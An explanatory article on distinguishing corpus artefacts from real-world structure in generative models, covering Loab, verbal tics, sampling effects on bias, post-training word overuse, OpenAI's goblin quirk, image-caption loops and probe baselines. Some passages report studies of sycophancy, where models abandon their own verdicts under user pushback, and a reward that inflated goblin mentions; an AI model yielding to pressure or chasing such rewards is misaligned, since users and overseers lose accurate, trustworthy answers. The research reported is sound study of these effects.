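# Telling data artefacts from genuine structure in what generative models learn from web-scale data

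## What counts as a data artefact in a generative model

A generative model is a program that produces new text or images after training on a very large number of existing ones, mostly from the web. Such models show regularities that their developers did not intend, such as an overused word, a stock pose or a recurring face. Some of these regularities also hold in the world, while others, called data artefacts, exist only because of how people wrote, collected or filtered the training material. Regularities can also arise after training, when developers adjust the model, users generate outputs or researchers analyse it. The output alone is rarely enough to tell these cases apart. A well-known unresolved case is Loab, a woman's face that the Sweden-based artist Steph Maj Swanson, who posts as Supercomposite, reported in September 2022.

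### Loab

In April 2022 Swanson was experimenting with an image generator, a model that turns a typed description (a prompt) into a picture. According to PC Gamer's *AI image generator births the horrific 'first cryptid of the latent space'*, Swanson gave the prompt a negative weight, which steers the model toward an image as unlike the description as possible. The first such prompt, "Brando::-1", produced something like a company logo, with a city skyline and the letters DIGITA PNTICS. Swanson wondered whether the opposite of the logo would be a picture of Marlon Brando, and typed "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1". The model then produced pictures of an older woman with red triangular patches on her cheeks. In *Loab*, Waite (2022) counts four of these pictures, one in the style of an album cover whose title gave the woman her name.

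Most of what followed used image prompts. Swanson fed a picture of Loab back into the generator, often blended with another picture, and reported that blending her with harmless images produced scenes full of blood and mutilation. Swanson also reported that the face survived several generations of this and sometimes returned after disappearing. *The Eerie True Story of The Nightmare Face Haunting The Internet* (Cassella, 2026) quotes Swanson's claim in the original thread that the generator "reproduced her more easily than most celebrities". That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Loab's picture came out of a generator and so is already the sort of picture a generator makes easily, unlike a press photograph of an actor. It would be fairer to compare her with other generated faces.

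Swanson called the link with gore an "emergent statistical accident" and gave PC Gamer two guesses about why the face seemed to appear in more than one generator. The generators might all rely in some way on CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits an image, or the cause might be a quirk of a dataset. PC Gamer printed the dataset's name as "RAION", presumably meaning LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images.

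Sceptics put more weight on the procedure. Read, in *Loab an AI horror story*, points out that many unsettling pictures in the thread don't look much like Loab, and that anyone who keeps blending a creepy portrait into other images should expect bits of the portrait to persist. Read also suggests that if a generator favours pleasant pictures, asking for the furthest thing from a prompt will tend to produce unpleasant ones. Read borrows Matthew Skala's geometrical argument that many starting points share the same few furthest points. Wherever a person stands in a square room, for example, the furthest spot is one of the four corners. Very different negative prompts could therefore lead to the same place. Skala conceded that although this place has to contain something, the argument does not explain why it should contain Loab or anything unpleasant.

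The arithmetic of negative prompts gives some support to the sceptics, at least in a model that anyone can inspect. Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, worked with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and combines them roughly as

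prediction = without + s × (with − without),

where s sets how strongly the prompt pulls. A negative prompt pushes the other way. It fixes a direction to move away from and leaves the destination open, so "opposite" is a loose word for the result. Fraser asked for a studio portrait of a woman while listing Marilyn Monroe's features as the negative prompt. Seven of the ten images contained a detectable face, and the faces had an average similarity of 0.071 on a face-recognition measure that gives identical faces a score of 1. Negative prompting alone had scattered the faces, with no sign of a single recurring woman. But ten images of one subject, with an ordinary positive prompt alongside, are a long way from a repeat of Swanson's experiment. In a separate part of the study, which used no negative Monroe prompt, Fraser also noticed an unwanted second face that kept emerging, so a recurring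 stranger is not peculiar to Loab.

Nobody can repeat the experiment, because Swanson never named the software. In Vice's *Why Does This Horrifying Woman Keep Appearing in AI-Generated Images?*, Swanson would not "confirm or deny" which model it was, but maintained that Loab exists in several. According to IFLScience's *Loab why does AI keep generating images of this slightly terrifying woman*, Swanson withheld the name to avoid starting a fashion for gory pictures. The double colon in the prompts hints at Midjourney, a commercial generator, because it matches the notation in Midjourney's help page *Multi-Prompts & Weights*, but other tools may share the notation. Midjourney's current rules also require the weights in a prompt to add up to a positive number, which would rule out "Brando::-1" on its own. Swanson told CNET, in remarks that the magazine Fate repeats, that the software had since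 changed and the exact technique no longer worked. In the same remarks, Swanson admitted to having "embellished the creepiness" but stood by the description of the process.

Without the model's name, other people cannot run the two prompts a thousand times and count the faces, or search the training images for a woman with red cheeks. Pfefferkorn and Sunde (2023), in *'Haunted' AI*, observe that the secrecy also feeds the ghost story. They add that the figure in the first published image is androgynous, with stubble on the lip and jaw, and that it was Swanson who presented it as a woman. Swanson said from the start that text queries could not find Loab, so it proves little that typing her name into Midjourney does not bring her up, a point Fate emphasises. A new sighting would not prove much either. Swanson told Waite that future models would train on everyone's pictures and memes of Loab,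 so a model that draws her today may have learned her from those.

In a second experiment, Fraser gave Stable Diffusion invented words to look for more cases like Crungus, a nonsense word that became famous in 2022 for producing much the same creature every time. One invented word, "skogum", consistently produced pictures of forests, which Fraser traced to "skog", the Swedish word for forest. Fraser was inconsistent in checking the words, rejecting "crashor" because it contains an English word but keeping "crashax", which also contains one. Other people can see that inconsistency and redo the work because Stable Diffusion is an open model, but they can't redo the work on Loab.

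### What a model learns, and where to look for it

A text model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous number of passages. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the words that actually came next slightly more probable. Formally, it lowers the total of −log p(next word | preceding words). An image generator such as Stable Diffusion receives captioned pictures with noise added, and training adjusts it to estimate the noise. Both procedures measure success only against the corpus, meaning the training text or images as they stood after collection and filtering, and never check a prediction against the world. Kelly, in *Latent Space as a New Medium*, likens a language model to a small zip file that contains all human knowledge. The file is made from human writing,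 so it also contains the peculiarities of that writing.

When a trained model processes an input, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a latent space, where similar inputs tend to give nearby points. Bergmann's *What is latent space?* defines latent space as a compressed representation of data that keeps only the essential features. Bongartz's *Marching The Manifold* turned CLIP's 768-dimensional latent space into a three-dimensional galaxy of 235,886 words, with related words in clusters. Swanson described latent space to Waite as a map on which related ideas lie close together. The comparison is useful, but no map in two or three dimensions can keep all the distances of a 768-dimensional space. A point in the space is a set of coordinates from which the model can compute a picture,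 not a stored picture. The model can compute pictures of people who never existed, so Loab need not have an original anywhere in the corpus.

Researchers read a model's activations with probes, which are small models, usually linear, that predict some property of the input from those activations. Suppose the inputs are city names and the property is latitude. The researcher records the activation vector h for each city, fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is close to the true latitude for some of the cities, and then tests the same w and b on the rest. If the predictions are good, the activations vary systematically with latitude. Such a pattern is a representation of latitude, whatever its origin.

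### From the world to a reported finding

A finding about a model comes at the end of a chain, and a pattern can enter at any link.

1. Events happen, and things have the properties they have.
2. People write about some of them and photograph some of them, and they prefer what is striking, saleable or new.
3. Crawlers, programs that download web pages, copy part of what people published. Filters then discard duplicates, spam and whatever else the developers do not want. The remainder is the corpus.
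4. Training fits the model to the corpus. The design of the model makes some patterns easier to pick up than others.
5. Post-training continues the process on chosen examples and reward signals, for instance ratings from people who compare two answers.
6. Sampling turns the model's probabilities into one particular output. The prompt, its weights and the random starting point all matter here.
7. Analysis begins when somebody selects outputs or activations, measures them and describes the result.

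The explanations of Loab belong to different links. A quirk of the dataset would belong to the third, and the shared use of CLIP to the fourth. A bias towards pleasant pictures could come from filtering or from post-training. Skala's corners and Read's point about blended portraits both concern sampling. The choice of which pictures to post and the decision to call the figure a woman are part of the analysis. Several of these explanations could be true together.

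### Artefact and genuine structure

A data artefact is a regularity that appears in a corpus because of how the corpus was gathered, and that is not true of the things the corpus is about. Genuine structure is a regularity that is true of those things and would reappear if someone gathered a corpus about the same world in a different way.

A model trained on photographs will tend to add rain when a user asks for an umbrella, because people open umbrellas when it rains. The same pattern would appear in diaries, traffic-camera footage and shops' sales records. Now suppose that many of the photographs came from stock-image sites whose contributors like a single red umbrella in a grey crowd. The model will draw too many red umbrellas, and footage from traffic cameras over the same streets would show fewer. Both patterns are in the training data, but only the first also exists in the world. Finding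 a pattern in the corpus is therefore not enough to show that it is an artefact, since the world causes much of what the corpus contains.

Whether a pattern is an artefact depends on what the corpus is supposed to be about. Stock photographers' taste for red umbrellas is also a fact about the world, and a historian of stock photography would count it as genuine structure. A pattern can also be partly an artefact. If umbrellas appear with rain in the street, but do so more often in photographs, the link is genuine and part of its strength is an artefact.

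A pattern that survives in a second corpus is not necessarily genuine structure. The belief that goldfish forget everything within seconds would turn up in newspapers, novels and forum posts, so regathering text would not remove it. The new data has to come from observations of goldfish rather than from people who repeat the story. Other patterns arise after the corpus is gathered. If the people who rate answers during post-training like a certain word, the model will overuse it whatever corpus it began with. This pattern survives a change of corpus but does not describe anything in the world, so it is neither a data artefact nor genuine structure.

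Researchers cannot gather the web afresh for every question, so they use substitutes. The most direct is to find the stage at which a pattern enters by comparing the corpus, the model before and after post-training, and outputs under different sampling settings. For patterns inside the model, researchers can compare a probe's score with baselines, the scores that something simpler would reach. They can also work out what shapes would follow from counts of nearby words alone. Running the same analysis on material that lacks the supposed structure shows whether the method itself creates the pattern. If the corpus is available, researchers can audit it by searching it or counting what it contains. They can also estimate which training examples an output depends on, then retrain the model without them. Comparing models with different designs or different data shows whether they learn the same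 pattern. Finally, researchers can find cases where the corpus differs from the world and check which of the two the model follows.

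## Finding the stage of production at which a pattern enters

An investigator first shows that a suspected pattern recurs, then changes one stage of production at a time (the prompt, the sampler, the base model, the post-training) to see which change removes it. Outsiders could not do this with Loab, but they can with an open model, and companies can with their own models.

### Showing that a pattern recurs

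An odd phrase that appears in three answers could be a habit or a coincidence. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the passage needs. They propose measuring its incidence, the number of responses that contain the expression divided by the number examined. Occurrences per thousand words would measure something different, since a single long answer can repeat a word ten times. Longer answers give every expression more chances to appear, so a model that writes more can seem to have more tics.

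Wu and colleagues also recommend finding candidate patterns in one sample and counting them in another. Among thousands of words, some will be unusually frequent in any sample by chance, and counting again in a fresh sample shows which ones. Results also depend on the exact model version and date. On 25 September 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced the model behind one of its services with a less repetitive one but kept the name, so anyone who counted repetitions before and after that date was unknowingly comparing two models.

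Random choices enter at two points, training and sampling. A sampling seed fixes the random choices behind one output, so repeating a prompt with many sampling seeds shows whether a pattern is typical of the model or appeared by chance. A training seed fixes the random choices made during training, and a pattern that is stable in one model may vanish if somebody trains it again with a different seed. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small chat model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, letting it grade its own answers. Half the runs used one wording of the request for a grade and half used another. The runs ended with different personas, one of which identified itself as the Guardian Angel of China. Sampling one of those models many times would not have revealed the personas of the other 59. However, Zhong calls this a toy project, and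 self-grading probably makes runs diverge more than ordinary training does.

### Changing the sampler

The easiest changes to make leave the trained model as it is. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, tested Stable Diffusion and smaller generators that work the same way. They varied the guidance scale (how strongly the prompt influences the image), the number of denoising steps, and the amount of fresh noise the sampler adds along the way. They measured bias as the share of images with the expected pairing, such as a lawyer who is a man.

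Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated portraits from the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", and a second model, LLaVA, judged whether each one showed a man. As the number of sampling steps increased, with no change to the model, the share of men rose from 0.949 to 0.987, and the remaining portraits fell from about 5% to about 1%. An image-quality score levelled off early while the share of men kept rising, so somebody who chose the settings by looking at the pictures would probably not notice the shift.

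These figures do not show that Stable Diffusion amplifies the bias of its corpus. Roos and colleagues had no figure for lawyers in LAION, its training data, because web captions differ too much from a short test prompt for a simple count to be a fair comparison. They made the comparison instead with small models they trained on handwritten digits, whose background colour matched the digit in a known proportion of cases. The generated digits matched their background colours less often than the training digits did when guidance was weak and steps were few, and more often when guidance was strong. The same model can therefore seem to reduce or amplify the bias of its corpus, depending on the sampling settings.

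Guidance works by moving away from the unprompted prediction, so it does not always strengthen the patterns in the corpus. In one dataset the digit nine usually had a grey background, which is in the middle of the colour range. Strong guidance pushed colours away from the middle, and the grey nines disappeared. More added noise generally went with more bias, although the team had expected it to produce more of the rare images.

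It is therefore hard to say which sampling settings reveal what a model has learned. Roos and colleagues suggest using a very large number of steps, where the numerical error is smallest. That is reasonable for the number of steps, but it leaves open which guidance scale to use, since strong guidance is designed to move samples away from the distribution the model learned. A claim about bias in an image model is safer if it holds over a range of settings.

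### Separating the base model from post-training

If a pattern survives changes of prompt and sampler, the next step is to compare the base model, trained only on web-scale data, with the version that developers release after post-training. The word "delve" is the best-known case. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had suddenly spread in biomedical abstracts and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused. The possible causes they considered included the corpus, the fine-tuning examples, the model's architecture, the request for scientific prose, human feedback and the sampling settings. The words were far rarer in research abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, and no regional variety of English stood out. This is only indirect evidence against the corpus as the source, because OpenAI has not published the corpus and Juzek and Ward had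 to use other collections instead.

A year later Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and released versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the same 9,853 abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's output and 51.4 times in the released version's, an increase of more than 8,000%. That percentage is imprecise because the base version used the word only once or twice in total, but the rise to more than a hundred uses is hard to dismiss. Of the 814 words that the released version used significantly more than the base version, 813 were also more frequent in its output than in the human originals.

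Post-training had added these words, but it has several parts, including example dialogues, safety training and human feedback. To test the role of human feedback, Juzek and Ward showed people pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of the suspect words they contained. They excluded nearly half of the 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The rest chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time. A preference this slight could still shape a model if training applied it over a great many comparisons. The experiment shows that human feedback could have increased the model's use of these words, but not that Meta's own raters shared the preference.

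Swapping the fine-tuning data between base models gives stronger evidence than comparing two versions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models on each of two sets of instruction examples, with three seeds per combination. They then scored the models on 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same base were more alike than models trained on the same examples. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean tighter and better separated groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by examples 0.028. Shuffled labels rarely scored as high as 0.104, but a score that low still means the groups are loose. The two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, differ in design as well as corpus, so the swap places the source of the biases before fine-tuning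 but can't show which of these differences is responsible.

The stage at which a pattern seems to enter can also depend on how one describes the pattern. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tracked models' tendency to give in to users across 741 saved versions from 30 training histories. They inserted a verdict on a moral question into the conversation as the model's own, had the user object, and measured how much more often the model changed the verdict than after a neutral remark. In the open model OLMo-3 7B, this excess rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when the developers introduced data containing instructions, well before post-training. In Apertus, it stayed low until fine-tuning. In most histories, the average tendency to give in was present before post-training.

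The results were different for the particular questions on which a model gave in. Huang and Cai used earlier versions of a model to predict these questions for the released version. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting from which verdicts change without pressure. Among models that shared a base with others, the base scored at most 0.15. The version saved after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers that raters prefer, scored between 0.85 and 0.98.

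This need not contradict the swap experiment, where the base models differed and there was no preference training, because a base model can establish a general tendency while later training determines where it appears. Huang and Cai add that the data, the training objective and the length of training often change together from one stage to the next, so finding the stage does not show which of them caused the pattern.

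### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI had access to every stage of production when it investigated why its models kept comparing things to goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained in November 2025 that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. When OpenAI looked into the complaints, a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be checked. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look alarming at the time, and OpenAI does not give the underlying rates.

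The creatures multiplied with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI split the count by personality, a setting with which users chose the tone of their answers. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of the goblins. The other 97.5% of responses shared the remaining 33.3%, so a Nerdy response contained on average

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many goblins as any other response. OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. A fashion for goblins on the web would reach the model through its corpus, and the corpus is the same whichever personality a user picks.

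The argument is good evidence against the explanation that the model learned to mention goblins whatever the prompt, but weaker evidence against the explanation that its corpus associates goblins with a certain kind of person. The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, and a model trained on the writing of fantasy enthusiasts might well have responded with goblins even if no reward had encouraged them. OpenAI accepts that the instructions explain part of the quirk. But goblin mentions seemed to increase from one release to the next, which made the company suspect that its training contributed.

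It therefore examined reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with these words higher. Because the comparison was within tasks, the difference can't be due to goblins being more common in answers to some tasks than others. Perhaps the answers with goblins were also more playful in other ways and scored higher for that reason. Scoring the same answer again with only the creature replaced would settle that. In either case, training on this reward would make goblins more common.

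The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but goblins also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. This fits with mentions being heavily clustered under the Nerdy instructions, because if both rates double, the habit has spread but the ratio between them stays the same.

Fine-tuning could then carry the habit further. Some of the rewarded answers contained creatures, so the model mentioned creatures more often. Developers then reused some of its answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example text. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Anyone who had searched only this data would have found the creatures and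 might have stopped looking, although OpenAI's evidence points to a reward from earlier training as the source.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop was almost inevitable, since most of the goblin mentions had come from that personality. GPT-5.5 is more informative because it never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction in the prompt that banned six creatures, all listed in Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*. It also published a command that lets users delete the instruction.

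For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data. Making both changes at once was sensible engineering, but a later decline will not show how much each contributed. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without the reward, and OpenAI describes no such pair of runs. The evidence against the reward is still strong, because OpenAI found that it gave higher scores to outputs with creature words and that the use of those words grew correspondingly during training. Why the reward gave goblins higher scores is still unexplained, and the corpus may be part of the reason.

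### The image and caption loop

Some patterns appear only when a model's output goes back in as input, as it did when Swanson blended pictures of Loab. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, automated a process of this kind. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. The team ran 700 chains of 100 rounds each, using 100 starting prompts, selected to be unlike one another, at each of seven temperatures. The temperature controls how freely LLaVA departs from its most probable words.

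Hintze and colleagues found 12 dominant motifs in chains of alternating images and captions, and call the results "visual elevator music". One chain started with a prime minister worrying about a peace deal, passed through a library and ended in a luxurious red room. Others ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night. Higher temperatures made the captions change more from round to round, but the same kinds of picture appeared at every temperature, so temperature is probably not the source of the motifs.

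All these runs kept the guidance scale at 7.5 and the number of steps at 50, although both kinds of setting altered the content of the pictures in the lawyer and digit experiments. In every round, the captioner was also told to describe the image "in vivid, artistic terms". A hundred such requests in a row might alone turn a house on a hillside into a lighthouse in a storm. Running chains that ask for plain descriptions would be an easy way to check this.

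The team paired four image generators with four captioners and ran 40 chains for each of the 16 pairs. An analysis of variance attributed 13.6% of the variation among chains to the captioner, 0.8% to particular combinations of captioner and generator, and 0.2% to the generator, a share too small to distinguish from zero. The remaining 85% or so was variation among chains that used the same pair of models.

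These percentages describe drift, which Hintze and colleagues measured as the distance between one caption and the next. They don't show that the captioner causes the lighthouses, since a chain can reach one in large steps or small ones. The measure also compares captions rather than pictures, so the captioner's habits affect the result more directly. Chains from all the pairs again ended in groups of similar images, with slight differences between pairs. This is better evidence about the motifs, and it makes it unlikely that one peculiar model was responsible for them.

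Hintze and colleagues write in their summary that the loops gravitate to "high-probability attractors in training data", but they did not test this on any training data. They neither counted lighthouses in a corpus nor trained a generator on a different one. Later in the paper they call the explanation only "likely" and suggest stock photography and tourist pictures as possible sources. Stock photography is a plausible source, but they leave the experiment with different datasets to future research. They also attribute the convergence to "deep architectural constraints", a different explanation, and their experiments do not distinguish between the two.

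There is also some reason to doubt the number 12. It comes from k-means clustering, which the team applied to numerical representations of the final captions. For a chosen number of clusters, k, the algorithm looks for k centres that minimise the total squared distance from each caption to its nearest centre. It will divide any collection into k groups, even one with no natural groups. To choose k, the team used the elbow method, which tries many values and picks the point after which adding clusters reduces the total only slightly. On many datasets the improvement tapers off gradually, so the choice is partly a matter of judgement.

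The method found between 14 and 20 clusters at each single temperature, but only 12 in all 700 captions together. Hintze and colleagues read the drop as a sign that chains at different temperatures end at the same motifs. Shared motifs would explain why the pooled count is not much larger than the separate ones, but not why it is smaller. If the chains ended at only 12 motifs, no single temperature could have more than 12. The count seems to reflect how finely the method happened to divide the captions. The labels also suggest this, since formal, pompous and palatial interiors are three motifs, while landscapes and animals together are one.

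Clustering does support the modest claim that a dozen broad themes describe the final captions fairly well. Comparing how far apart the chains were at the beginning and at the end would show convergence more directly. Even that comparison needs care, because the starting prompts were miniature stories, while the later captions all followed the same instruction, which would make them more alike whatever they described. The motifs may not be final either, since chains occasionally switched motifs in a few longer runs, which the team did not analyse systematically.

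## Probes and the baselines they must beat

A researcher can count how often a model's answers mention goblins, but some patterns appear only in the model's activations and take a probe to find. Probes find patterns in almost any network, including untrained ones, so a probe's score means little until it is compared with the score of a simpler baseline.

### How a linear probe works

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes to look for a map of the world in Llama-2, a family of open language models from Meta. For each of n place names, they recorded one layer's activation vector at the last token (word or piece of a word). These vectors are the rows of an n × d matrix A, where d is 4,096 in the smallest Llama-2 model. The matrix Y contains the true latitude and longitude of each place. The probe's weights form a matrix W, and its predictions are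 AW.

With thousands of weights to fit, a probe could match the training places by exploiting accidents among them. Ridge regression discourages this with a penalty on large weights. It chooses the W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

and the solution is

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To choose λ, the researcher leaves out one training place at a time, predicts it from the others, and keeps the value that gives the smallest errors.

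The final score comes from places that had no part in the fit. For true values y with mean ȳ, and predictions ŷ,

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

Perfect predictions give an R² of 1. Predicting the average latitude for every place gives 0, and worse predictions give a negative value. A high R² on held-out places means a linear formula can recover the coordinates from the activations but, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out, not that the model uses them.

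### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from what the model has learned. In 2019, probes could label parts of speech with about 97% accuracy from the activations of ELMo, a language model. But many words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe that recognised individual words could score well by memorising a label for each.

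Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes rely on memorisation by assigning each distinct word one of 45 labels at random and keeping that label wherever the word appeared. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real grammar task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network was negligibly better on the real task but much better at memorising random labels, which is one reason most researchers prefer linear probes.

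But selectivity can mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe was the least selective of those compared, although another test gave the opposite ranking. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. A representation that makes words easy to identify also makes random labels easy to memorise.

Control tasks are even easier to beat when the probe predicts map coordinates. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, shuffled the coordinates among the places, retrained the probe ten times on shuffled data, and reported the proportion of the shuffled error that the real probe removed. But the places used for testing do not appear in training, so memorising doesn't help, and a probe trained on shuffled coordinates can do little better than guess the average, which almost any real signal would beat.

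Shuffling labels is a harder test when it leaves a suspected shortcut intact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. Probes are scored by AUC, the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is chance. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

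Another baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the network with an untrained one of the same design, with random parameters. Such a network still scores above chance because it gives different words different vectors, and similar inputs stay fairly similar as they pass through its random layers. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for readable features scored 0.608 on an untrained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.801 on the trained model, where chance is again 0.5. The trained model's score is about three times as far above chance as the untrained one's, but reporting 0.801 alone would credit training with some of what the word vectors supplied.

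The untrained baseline and the control task can lead to different conclusions, so it helps to use both. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had an accuracy of 96.6 on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. On accuracy alone, training seemed to add almost nothing. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied more on the identity of each word when the network was untrained.

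*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the untrained baseline into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had made so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance. For a probe, the proposed test randomises the network B times, counts the k random networks that score at least as well as the trained one, and computes

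p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. When the language model BERT was tested on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, every layer scored well above chance, but no layer was distinguishable from the 100 random versions.

The same paper reruns Gurnee and Tegmark's map test on Pythia-160M, a very small open model, this time keeping the trained word vectors at the input and randomising only the layers above them. A probe on the input vectors alone reached an R² of about 0.45. After the randomised layers, this fell to about 0.38, while the final trained layers scored clearly higher than the randomised ones. Training the layers therefore improved the map, but much of it could already be recovered from the input vectors.

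### Place and time in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark had worked with much larger models. They collected six sets of names with known positions in space or time, including places around the world, places in New York City, historical figures with their years of death, and news headlines. For places around the world, the linear probe reached an R² of 0.881 on the Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.911 on the one with 70 billion. For year of death, the figures were 0.785 and 0.835. The probe did much worse on places in New York, at 0.219 and 0.359, presumably because few people write about individual bus stops and schools. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones.

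They asked whether modern language models learn a huge collection of superficial statistics or something more coherent that reflects the real world. They took these results as evidence for the second, and concluded that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model".

Gurnee and Tegmark also recognised that the result could be misleading. Suppose the model has one direction in its activations for "in France", another for "in Peru", and so on, but no information about where these countries are. A probe could still produce a good map by multiplying each direction by the country's latitude and adding the results, but the geography would come from the probe's training labels. To check for this, they withheld one country at a time from the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own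 prediction was. Guessing gives 0.5, and lower is better. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was withheld. The probe tended to put the withheld country in the right direction but the wrong position. They called this weak evidence that the model itself had learned the geography, and conceded that a hierarchy of membership features, such as regions that cross borders, could also produce it.

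Stronger evidence comes from individual neurons whose activity tracked location, even though no one had trained them on coordinates. These neurons make it unlikely that the geographic structure came from training the probe, but they could still be responding to regional vocabulary.

The map is easy to reproduce. The blog post *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) trained a probe on Llama-3-8B to predict the three-dimensional positions of landmarks, and got a globe with an average error of 535 miles. The test excluded about 7,000 landmarks that the model had placed in the wrong country. This is a sensible way to remove places the model has not learned, but it also guarantees that the model can name the country of every remaining landmark. Commenters pointed out that much simpler systems, based on which words appear together, had produced such maps for years. One of them, gwern,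 remarked that if a simple table of word statistics obviously has no world model, then a map is no evidence that a language model has one, but if a map is good evidence, then perhaps the table has a world model too.

### Word vectors as a baseline

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, quantified the readers' objection. The baseline uses static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it in a corpus. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and ran Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis on these averages, using their 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, the same kind of probe, and the same split into training and test items. No network processes the name, and the average ignores word order.

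The averaged vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on places and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death, depending on which of three published sets of word vectors was used. Llama-2 scores much higher, but a simple lookup table of word vectors also contains a large part of the structure that looked like a discovery about language models.

An average of word vectors can't separate the country Georgia from the American state, because the vector for "Georgia" blends the two. Barenholtz therefore also tried entity vectors, each of which represents a single Wikipedia article. Their training uses the words around links to an article and the other articles it is linked with, so the two Georgias get different vectors, though each vector is still fixed. The table gives results for the 5,984 test places that have an entity vector. The last column is the correlation between predicted and true positions after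 subtracting each country's average from both, which measures how well a probe orders places within a country.

| What the probe reads | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| fastText word vectors, averaged | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.12 / 0.08 |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
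| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

Barenholtz writes that the entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates. They do in R², but the median error is 1,192 km for Pythia and 2,448 km for the entity vectors. R² squares the errors, so placing one location on the wrong continent can outweigh many accurate predictions. Pythia is probably more precise on most places and very wrong on a few. The gap between Llama-2 and the entity vectors also looks larger in kilometres than in R². On year of death, the entity vectors came closer to Llama-2, scoring 0.80 against its 0.82, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

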